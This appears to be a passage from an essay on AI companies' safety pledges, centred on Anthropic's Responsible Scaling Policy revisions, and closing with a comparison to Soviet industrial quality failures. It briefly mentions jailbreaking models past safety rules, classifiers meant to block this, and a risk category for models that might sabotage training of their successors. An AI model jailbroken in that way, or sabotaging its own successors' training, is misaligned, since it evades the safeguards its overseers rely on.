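| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" refers to how well a company has prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Nobody did better than a D+.

These grades measure safety practice, which can be poor even when a company has broken no promise. DeepSeek received a failing grade although it had never signed the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic came first despite recently weakening its own scaling policy.

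The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold. Anthropic moved from committing to pause towards committing to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", presumably because other developers had treated its policy as a model.

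Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their AI. Google's ban dated from 2018, when employees protested against a Pentagon project. Wildeford notes that the company cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape when it withdrew the pledge. These reversals show that a company can drop even a well-known and clearly worded promise without any immediate penalty, although a change of mind about national defence isn't necessarily a decline in safety, and some people would call it responsible.

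The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral evaluator. It campaigns for strict regulation, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several prominent panel members share its worries about advanced AI. Its position is also part of the scoring. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which four of the nine did not.

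The institute also sets no fixed weights for the indicators and keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or one gave a B and another a D. A panel with different views might well have graded every company higher. The finding about pause pledges is more robust, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's framework.

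Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It publishes its model weights, so businesses can add the safety controls they need and outsiders can examine the models. Mistral added that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. The objection about open models is fair when grades reward controls that only a closed provider can apply. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul, since Meta had also released open models when it published its first framework.

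### Promises that companies kept

Kept promises attract less attention than broken ones, so a list drawn from news coverage will make the record look worse than it is. In August 2024, for example, Altman promised the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to OpenAI's next major model, as PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access* (2024) reports. Wang and colleagues found that by the end of that year, both OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. Access doesn't give the institute the power to block a release, but Altman hadn't promised that power.

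Companies also did fairly well at labelling AI-generated content. The eight White House signatories that make audio or image models scored 84% on average, and six of them sit on the steering committee of a body that sets a technical standard for such labels. Companies have their own reasons to want a common standard, which saves each of them from inventing one and helps keep fakes from discrediting their products.

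OpenAI kept another promise early. In October 2025, as part of a deal that let it restructure as a for-profit company, it agreed with California's attorney general to add, within a year, a director who would sit only on the board of its nonprofit parent. Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026, more than six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement but objects that 9 of the 11 nonprofit directors still sit on the for-profit company's board as well, which the agreement allows.

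In 2024 OpenAI also promised not to enforce agreements that barred former employees from criticising it, except where the agreement was mutual. It later announced that it had changed its policies. This matters for the other promises because several people who described the Superalignment team's treatment feared those agreements.

AI companies may have kept some promises in ways that outsiders cannot verify. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, agreed to warn one another about dangerous capabilities, security flaws and attacks. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had shared such information, but did not say which members or what kinds of incident were involved, according to the Future of Life Institute. The secrecy is understandable because publishing a flaw can help attackers exploit it, but it means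 the only evidence that the companies kept the agreement comes from their own association.

Companies also do some safety work they never promised, which a count of kept and broken promises would miss. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Yet between February 2024 and February 2026 it published nine reports on how people had misused its models and how it had responded.

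### Vague wording, missing resources and later revision

The main cases sort into the five outcomes as follows, though several of the classifications are debatable:

| Promise | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Kept, though xAI finished late |
| Publish a safety framework | Mistral, Z.ai | Missed |
| Give a US government institute early access to a model | OpenAI | Kept, as far as the signed agreement shows |
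| Add a nonprofit-only director | OpenAI | Kept |
| Join a forum for sharing information on risks | 16 White House signatories | Kept, but perhaps only in letter by nine of them |
| Protect model weights | 16 White House signatories | Mostly impossible to verify |
| Devote 20% of July 2023 compute to controlling superintelligence | OpenAI | Missed for the team, then rewritten |
| Pause alone if a model nears a danger threshold | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Rewritten |

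Vague wording accounts for much of the trouble with the White House commitments. Two researchers used public documents to answer the same yes-or-no questions, and initially disagreed on 117 of 480 answers. Two people who each said yes at random 53% of the time would have disagreed on about 239. The researchers therefore agreed much more often than chance would predict, but they were still far from certain what counted as compliance. Wang and colleagues blame the disagreement partly on the wording. It is unclear, for example, how much a company must do to "advance privacy".

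The forum commitment in the table is an example of this. All 16 companies met the requirement to join a forum by joining a consortium run by a government agency. Wang and colleagues could confirm for only seven companies that any forum they belonged to was used to share information about risks. The other nine may have joined without sharing anything important, and the wording would still have let them claim they had kept the promise.

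There is less evidence that companies lacked the resources to keep their promises. Apple and Nvidia are among the world's richest companies, yet Apple scored lowest on the White House commitments and Nvidia scored 50%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum did average 74%, compared with 41% for the other signatories, which might suggest that large companies can afford more safety work. But OpenAI was buying more compute than almost anyone while its Superalignment team was short of it, because executives chose to use the chips for something else.

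Companies retreated from their pause pledges, the promises that matter most if the danger is a catastrophe, by revising them later. A company that had clearly promised to stop at a threshold could hardly pass it and claim to have complied, but it could publish a new version of its own framework. Vagueness and revision are therefore partly substitutes, since a company seldom needs to rewrite a promise that it can interpret as it likes.

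A promise can also lose its force while its wording stays the same. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building safe, human-level AI, and to help that rival instead. Amodei, then at OpenAI, made this clause a top priority in the 2019 negotiations over Microsoft's investment. As the deal closed, he found that it let Microsoft block any merger with such a rival, according to Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker's account of his notes. Amodei now runs a competitor, so he has a stake in this account. If his notes are accurate, anyone who read only the charter would have thought the promise was intact.

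Of the three explanations, revision fits the most serious failures, and vague wording fits the largest number of doubtful cases. The promises that companies clearly kept were mostly specific, but they were also easy to keep, such as publishing a document, adding a seat to a board, or giving a government tester access. The 20% pledge was also specific, at least about the amount, but the company failed to keep it while the team still needed the chips. Clear wording makes a broken promise easier to see, but it doesn't make a company willing to commit the resources needed to keep it.

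## Why safety promises give way when they become costly

The AI companies that had pledged to pause near a danger threshold backed out by rewriting the pledge. Even a sincere promise can fail this way. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best plan to announce today may not be the best plan to follow later, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. Economists call such a plan time inconsistent. In one of the paper's examples, a government that wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain should announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, defences are worth the money, so the government will pay. People who foresee this build anyway.

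Suppose an AI company promises to pause if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. If people believe the promise, it is worth $3 billion to the company through easier hiring, loyal customers and friendlier regulators. There is a 20% chance that the company will have to pause, at a cost of $10 billion, so keeping the promise costs $2 billion on average and the promise is worth making. But by the time the danger arrives, the company has already received the $3 billion in benefits. Pausing would still cost $10 billion, while breaking the promise would cost perhaps $4 billion in lost trust, so the company breaks it.

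If outsiders work this out, they won't believe the promise, and the company will gain nothing from it. In that case, the company would be $1 billion better off if it couldn't break its promise. If they don't work it out, the company gains $2.2 billion on average, more than an honest promise would bring. A company may therefore prefer a promise that only sounds binding.

People who understand the problem will believe the company's promise only if the company has made breaking it worse for itself than keeping it. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to accept $16,000. The buyer's refusal to go higher isn't convincing, because the buyer would still gain by paying $17,000. But suppose the buyer has made an enforceable bet with someone else and will forfeit $5,000 by paying more than $16,000. Giving in would now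 cost more than the house is worth to the buyer, so the seller has to take the refusal seriously. The bet works only if the buyer can't cancel it, and a company that wants to bind itself must likewise give up the power to revise its promise.

The cost of keeping a promise can also grow after a company makes it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts Anthropic's value at about $4 billion when the company published its scaling policy in 2023 and $380 billion when it dropped the pause commitment in 2026. If a pause would cost 5% of the company's value, that cost rose from $200 million to $19 billion. Anthropic's reputation was presumably worth more by then too, so the temptation to break the commitment may not have grown in proportion.

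A company may also drop a promise because it has learned that the promise was bad, which is how Anthropic explains its own revision. One way to distinguish this from dropping a promise because it became hard to keep is to ask whether the company could have foreseen its reasons when it made the promise.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and no AI company had published such a framework before. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's core as a set of if-then commitments. The company called each set of required safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), with higher numbers for stricter sets. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, says that under this version Anthropic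 would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

The first version also had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. The second version, in October 2024, widened the clause so that a single careless competitor could release Anthropic from its most demanding obligations. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic would put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

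Escape clauses were part of the idea from the beginning. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop it in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, quotes the full passage from METR's original advice in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Under that advice, a developer that used its escape clause was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. This admission would have made the clause embarrassing to use, but Anthropic could avoid the embarrassment by changing the policy first.

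Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the policy's versions, and in the October 2024 entry it admits four shortfalls in the first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed little risk, which is plausible. In three of the four cases, it also changed or clarified the policy so that the same conduct would comply in future. For instance, it extended the longest permitted gap between tests from three months to six.

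In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people build weapons. That same month it amended a footnote on the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic could not realistically have met that requirement in the time available. He may be right, but Anthropic still narrowed the standard to something it could meet when the standard came due.

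### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. These are the main changes:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | No such commitment |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
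| Planning ahead | Safeguards set for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards set for one level |
| A model that can do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic must argue in writing that it has made the risk acceptable | Threshold removed |
| Risk reports | Reports on particular models or safeguards | A report every three to six months on all public models and the riskier internal ones |
| Safety goals | No roadmap | A public roadmap of nonbinding goals with dates |
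| Rivals with better safeguards | No commitment | A serious effort to match them at similar cost |
| Oversight | A responsible officer, anonymous reporting and a yearly outside check of procedures | Kept, with board approval for some risk reports |

Anthropic also added a category for models that might sabotage the training of their successors, and removed radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why.

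The change affects what Anthropic will do about stronger models and did not weaken the safeguards it already had. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started from strict safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if its rivals were lax. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Two companies following the old policy could stay strict indefinitely, since neither would have a reason to relax, whereas two following the new one could each wait for the other to strengthen its safeguards first.

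By May, the policy had gone through eight versions in 32 months. Version 3.1, in April, stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect most of Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

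Anthropic described another change in version 3.1 as a clarification. The policy's threshold for AI research was a model that could compress two years of progress into one. This could mean that AI had doubled researchers' productivity or that it had doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic said it meant the second. Under Greenblatt's formula, in which progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55, doubling productivity makes software progress only about 1.5 times as fast. To double the pace with the same compute, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. Careful readers of the February text could therefore have disagreed for a long time about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

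### Anthropic's case for the revision

Anthropic's argument has four premises, and the evidence for them varies. The first is that thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Suppose 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones pass a test. If the company initially thought its model was equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, a pass raises the chance of danger only from 50% to 52%. More thorough studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. According to Karnofsky, nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

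This premise is well supported, but it doesn't by itself count against pausing. Anthropic faced the same ambiguity in 2025 and applied the safeguards as a precaution, which it could do because they were fairly inexpensive. Ambiguity is a bigger obstacle to persuading others, since a company that can't show its models are dangerous is unlikely to get governments or rivals to stop.

The claim that rivals wouldn't stop is harder to assess. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Tech Trenches reports. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, but he doesn't name them. Seven months later, the heads of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, which is some evidence against this view, though such endorsements are easy to make. Anthropic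 also assumes that the world is safer if it stays at the frontier, where it can do safety research and influence others. That is true only if it remains more careful than its rivals, and matching their pace to keep its influence may require it to give up some of that care.

Anthropic also argues that no company could build some of the safeguards alone. It cites a RAND report that calls the strictest level of security for model weights, SL5, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. But the requirement that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations was one level lower, SL4, so the quotation doesn't show that SL4 was out of reach for a single company. Karnofsky's judgement is more relevant. Anthropic's leaders thought they might need to protect models from state-backed thieves within about two years, and he saw no plausible way to do that without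 pausing for a long time or slowing down almost as much.

He also admits that this was foreseeable. When he helped design such policies in 2023, he already believed that if powerful AI came very soon, companies couldn't secure it against states. But he thought it was good to agree on the aim, and that companies would "figure something out" if time ran short and there was still no regulation. Someone who makes a promise on those terms expects that they may not keep it, so on this point Anthropic's revision looks more like time inconsistency than learning.

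The last premise is that governments have done too little. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would prompt officials to act, but American policy turned towards economic growth and competition with other countries. California, New York and the European Union did adopt rules that require developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic counts these rules among its policy's successes, but they don't require anyone to pause. Williams and Freund accept that the political climate is difficult, but argue that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign for it harder than Anthropic has.

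Even if all four premises are true, the old policy already had an escape clause for dealing with reckless rivals. Karnofsky considered keeping the policy and invoking the clause when necessary. He rejected this partly because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, one built around achievable goals and the other around whatever would make the risk very low. He also expected that nobody would be alarmed when Anthropic used the clause, and that other developers would conclude they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Some developers could draw the same conclusion from version 3.0.

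### Stronger safeguards and pressure to find models harmless

Karnofsky credits the old policy with one clear success, making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) for help with chemical and biological weapons. He believes the company would not have achieved this without something like the policy. Researchers gave priority to classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, because the policy called for that kind of protection. Many other departments then had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and get partner companies to run them too. Without a public goal that the leadership supported, some teams would probably have treated this work as somebody else's job.

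A commenter on Karnofsky's post thought the success was too small to matter. The commenter estimated that a determined person can jailbreak almost any model in about ten hours, which is very little time for someone building a biological weapon. The commenter had spent only about five hours on the question and said the estimate could be wrong. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

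The policy's effects on security were more mixed. It led Anthropic to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes very large models harder to steal. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

Karnofsky's main complaint is about how Anthropic judged its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause or slow down, at great cost. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

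Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic give him a stake in defending it. The admission is more believable because it somewhat embarrasses the company, but it also supports his case for the new policy. The public record is consistent with the admission. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do a junior researcher's job, but admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed this ability as a threshold. Anthropic did publish a sabotage risk report for the model, as it had promised to do for all its stronger models.

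When a company decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold and faces a penalty if it has, a heavier penalty makes the promise more valuable if the company judges honestly, but also gives it more reason not to. An ambiguous threshold makes this problem worse, because staff can reach the convenient conclusion without lying. Karnofsky's solution was to reduce the penalty, and he predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once doing so no longer meant stopping.

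Events in November 2026 gave some support to this prediction. On 10 November, less than nine months after it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the earlier one was only about that model.

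The threshold is close to one that could have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down under the old policy. Under the new policy, Anthropic only has to pursue the relevant goals on its roadmap. It might never have made the announcement if it had still risked a forced pause or slowdown. But AI was also doing much more of Anthropic's research by November, so the company may have had more to declare. It also had a legal reason to be frank with investors. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that in an earlier filing the company had admitted it hadn't always noticed right away when its progress sped up.

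Karnofsky also expected staff to work harder towards goals they could reach. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the experimental security projects on its roadmap and finished a review of how it keeps data. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed a third goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system meant to find every jailbreak that the hundreds of outsiders in its reward scheme could find. This goal had some substance, since Anthropic had been only moderately confident of meeting it. But Anthropic both sets the goals and judges whether it has met them, and none of the three required it to give up a product or delay a model.

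### What the critics say

The critics' most basic objection, which comes from Schelling, is that the policy never bound Anthropic if Anthropic could rewrite it whenever it liked. Karnofsky replies that revising it was far from easy, since the change took a year after he began pushing for it in February 2025. In an industry where the leaders are a few months apart, a year's delay is a real constraint. But smaller changes went through much faster. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard only six weeks after its previous revision. Anthropic's own staff also did the work of revising the policy, and nobody outside the company had the power to block the changes.

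Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic either. In May 2026, three months after the revision, they valued it at $965 billion. The valuation is a poor measure of how much trust the company lost through the revision, because its business was also growing very quickly. But it suggests that a company in the same position would not expect a large financial penalty.

Other critics stress that people relied on the pledge. The commenter who doubted the jailbreak result reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. The image refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up and ignore his pleas for release so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The commenter had also warned employees that no AI company could secure its models against state-backed hackers in time, but they dismissed the warning. Some critics add that people chose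 jobs because of the pledge, though few have given specifics.

Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He replies that the policy always allowed revisions, and that critics should ask whether each change was good instead of treating any loosening as dishonourable. But a promise is useful to other people because they don't have to judge its merits again every time it becomes inconvenient. If Anthropic may drop any commitment it now thinks unwise, outsiders learn from its commitments only what it currently intends to do.

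The revision may also have given other companies an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will weaken theirs without adding anything like Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic can't be responsible for the industry's whole retreat, because OpenAI had added its escape clause ten months earlier. Karnofsky believes that no frontier developer would have paused for long under such a policy anyway, so little is lost by admitting it.

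In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argues instead that the policy was inadequate from the start because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots already cause. On this view, losing the pause commitment matters less, because the commitment would never have covered fraud or ordinary errors.

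Williams and Freund have mixed views of the revision. They disliked it at first, mainly because Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. A pause would also have shown the world that the company was seriously worried, in a way that a report expressing concern doesn't. They became more positive as they studied the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they value the risk reports, which explain why the company went ahead and cover models it uses only internally. Their remaining objection is that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. It must submit a risk report to outside reviewers only if a model is extremely capable and the company has heavily redacted the report, although it has also sought outside reviews that the policy didn't require.

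Anthropic also has a separate document for meeting its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints thezvi reproduces, calls this framework weaker than the policy and says it has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. If he is right, Anthropic's more ambitious plans are in the policy, which it can change more freely.

### The November 2026 statement

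The dispute became public again on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include campaigners for a pause, people who want AI to develop faster, and Oliver Hart, an economist who won a Nobel prize for work on contracts.

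Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) presents the February revision as central to the charge. It cites a press release in which the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, argues that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening earlier commitments. Exame notes that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models. The signatories don't claim that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals, and the Future of Life Institute had ranked it first that summer. Some signatories have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

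The statement says that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which is an unfair description of the February revision. The company announced that revision and explained its reasons at length, and even Tech Trenches, a harsh critic, says Anthropic didn't hide it. "Quietly" better fits the 2025 change to the footnote on insiders, because that appeared as a minor revision in a log.

According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the centre alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. If that is true, Anthropic's justification for dropping its commitment is weaker, because the company helped cause some of the government inaction it cited. Amodei cites the company's support for California's SB 53 as evidence of the opposite. He and the centre could both be right, but about different bills.

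Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Twelve days after the statement, Amodei addressed the same tension in his second essay on pacing. He acknowledged that a leading company speeds up the whole field, said Anthropic had made many mistakes in handling this, and argued that its record still justified the strategy. He also wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is weaker than the 2023 pledge because it sets no threshold and leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

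The six-week training delay he announced is a more substantial answer. Anthropic wanted time to better protect its model weights and raise its alignment standards, and no incident had prompted the delay, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others. It had never promised to do any of this, so a company can slow down without a binding commitment, though it can also decide not to next time.

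### Whether the revision was wise, and whether it broke a promise

Whether a policy change is wise is a separate question from whether it breaks a promise. A company can be wise to break a bad promise, for example. Much of the argument over version 3.0 treats the two questions as one. Karnofsky mostly defends the new policy on its merits, while many critics object to how Anthropic treated its earlier promises.

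Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, because pausing would have left Anthropic behind and using the escape clause would have tempted it to play down the risk. If Anthropic was never going to pause for years, they are right, because a rule that nobody intends to follow gives false reassurance. This rule also seems to have distorted the company's judgement of its own models.

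But Anthropic could have made a smaller promise instead. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals, or required board approval to release any model above a certain level of ability. Judging by the November delay, Anthropic could also have promised to wait a fixed time, such as six weeks, whenever it met a threshold. Karnofsky objects to binding commitments because nobody can specify in advance when a unilateral pause would do good. That is a strong argument against an open-ended pause, but a much weaker one against a short delay, which the company has since shown it can manage. The revision was probably better than leaving the old policy alone, but Anthropic gave up more than its reasons justified.

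Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what counts as the promise. If it was the written policy, Anthropic did not break it. The policy allowed for revision and had an escape clause, and Anthropic changed the terms when, by its own assessment, no model had triggered a pause.

But Anthropic had also described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Its employees told outsiders that the policy was binding, and the company didn't correct them. Normally, only the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it, but Anthropic released itself without giving a say to the people who had relied on the policy. It broke its word to those who had believed its employees, although anyone who had read the footnotes had been warned.

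## Why Soviet planning neglected quality and safety

Unlike Anthropic, which could loosen its safety commitments because it had written them itself, Soviet factory managers had no power over the rules they worked under. A 1929 law, which the government strengthened in 1933 and 1940, made them criminally liable for negligence over quality. They also faced no pressure from rivals or shareholders. Yet the 1933 version was no longer enforced by 1939, according to *Quality, experience, and monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison, 2006), and Soviet leaders were still campaigning against shoddy goods in the 1980s.

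Most of the evidence concerns quality, which only partly overlaps with safety. The same pressures produced both nuisances, such as televisions that went blank, and defects that could kill, such as cracked tank hulls.

### How managers earned their bonuses

Communist Party leaders set the country's priorities, and the state planning committee, Gosplan, turned them into output targets. Ministries then divided the targets among their factories. The planners depended on the factories for information about costs and capacity, so a manager could bargain over a target before it became final. The target was usually total output in roubles at fixed prices, with a technical specification for each product.

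Planners could count output far more easily than they could judge its quality, because only the workers knew which steps they had skipped and only the users knew what broke. *Voenpriemka* (Harrison and Simonov, 2000) notes that news of defects had to pass up through officials who had their own output targets and could dismiss complaints as grumbling.

Managers and workers earned a substantial part of their income from bonuses for meeting the plan, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987). It quotes a Soviet journalist who explained that a manager could lose his job for missing the plan but would at worst be reprimanded for poor quality. In 1934 the managers of aircraft factory no. 24 were penalised for poor work, and three days later received bonuses for fulfilling the previous year's plan.

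Economists call the measured target a success indicator. Suppose a factory has a target of 110 units a month and can use the same workers and materials to make either 100 sound units or 120 poor ones. The manager earns 1,000 roubles, plus 300 for meeting the target and 20 for each unit above it. A sound unit is worth 100 roubles to its user, and a poor one is worth 60.

| | 100 sound units | 120 poor units |
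|---|---|---|
| Share of target met | 91% | 109% |
| Manager's pay | 1,000 roubles | 1,500 roubles |
| Value to users | 10,000 roubles | 7,200 roubles |

The manager chooses the poor units. Official statistics show 20% more output, but users get 28% less value. Cutting the target to 100 wouldn't help, because the manager would still earn more for the poor units (1,700 roubles) than for the sound ones (1,300 roubles). A fine could work, but if the authorities punished only one manager in ten, it would have to exceed 5,000 roubles to outweigh the extra pay. Managers across the whole economy faced this problem, which is an example of Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task problem.

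### Rising targets and last-minute rushes

Planners commonly based a factory's next target on what it had just produced, so good performance made the next target harder to meet. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In the example, a manager who makes 120 poor units may face a target of 120 the next month. Going back to 100 sound units would then meet only 83% of the plan, so a temporary lapse in quality becomes hard to reverse.

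The ratchet also encourages managers to hide what their factories can do, because raising output slowly can earn the same bonus with less risk of missing a target. Suppose that each month's output becomes the next month's target. One manager produces 120 units every month for five months. Another produces 112 in the first month and adds two each month, reaching 120 in the fifth. Both earn 1,700 roubles in bonuses over the five months, because each increase counts as extra output only once. But if late steel deliveries limit both factories to 114 units in the third month, the first manager misses the target and loses the bonus, while the second still meets it.

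Better equipment might have let a factory make 120 defect-free units. But installing it meant stopping production, which put the current plan at risk, so the CIA concluded that managers had little reason to modernise.

Work also bunched up before each deadline. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, complained of plants that did half the month's plan in the last ten days, which meant doubling their daily pace. In civilian industry, factory inspectors commonly relaxed their standards just as the rush began.

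If the rush failed, a manager could count unfinished goods as output. Russians called these false additions *pripiski*. In 1943 and 1944, one weapons factory typically needed 5 to 20 days of the following month to complete the output it had already reported. This delayed the new month's work and made another rush likely.

### Captive customers and soft budgets

A dissatisfied Soviet buyer could seldom switch suppliers. The law allowed buyers to demand a refund or sue for damages, but a case took time and antagonised a supplier the buyer would need again the next year. Many enterprises instead paid unofficial agents, called *tolkachi*, to live near a supplier and press for deliveries. Shortages also gave buyers reason to accept bad goods, since they might otherwise get none.

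A supplier that lost money wasn't in much danger either. János Kornai, a Hungarian economist, used the term "soft budget constraint" for the expectation that someone will cover an organisation's losses and keep it going. The state could do this with a subsidy, a tax concession or a cheap loan, or by approving a higher price. In 1935 the defence ministry paid 123,900 roubles a tonne for a substance called V-10 that cost no more than 70,000 to make, although the official markup was 3%.

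This arrangement could even make rejects profitable. The finance minister, Grigory Grinko, complained in 1937 that the final price of military goods covered all the factory's costs, including the cost of its rejects. The factory could then sell the rejects to less demanding customers, and sometimes to the army for training.

The same problem continued into the 1980s. In a Soviet press interview translated in the US government series JPRS *Soviet Union Economic Affairs* (1988), the economist Pavel Bunich said that unprofitable enterprises paid nothing into their ministry's funds and received the most from them. A successful tyre maker in Dnepropetrovsk was due to lose 84.7% of its profits in 1990.

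Soft budgets contributed to neglect in Soviet industry because they protected suppliers of poor goods from dissatisfied customers, while the output plan still penalised slow production. A soft budget doesn't cause neglect by itself, since a factory that can't go bankrupt could spend generously on quality, and Rose's study of airlines suggests that lack of money is one reason firms cut corners.

### Inspection and campaigns before 1987

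Every Soviet factory had a department of technical control, which was supposed to approve goods before they left, but its staff depended on the factory's director. At a meeting of weapons-factory inspectors in 1947, one said the director and chief engineer settled 99% of disputes in favour of production. Another had refused to pass defective goods without a written order. The director gave way, and two months later the inspector lost his job.

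The inspectors at that meeting agreed that their departments should ideally be independent of the directors. But reporting to the ministry might not have helped much, because the ministry had its own plan to fulfil. In 1938 the minister for the defence industry, Mikhail Kaganovich, had proposed that inspectors answer to the director instead, so that it would be clear whom to blame for defects. Harrison and Simonov doubt that either arrangement would have changed much, since both left inspection to the supplier.

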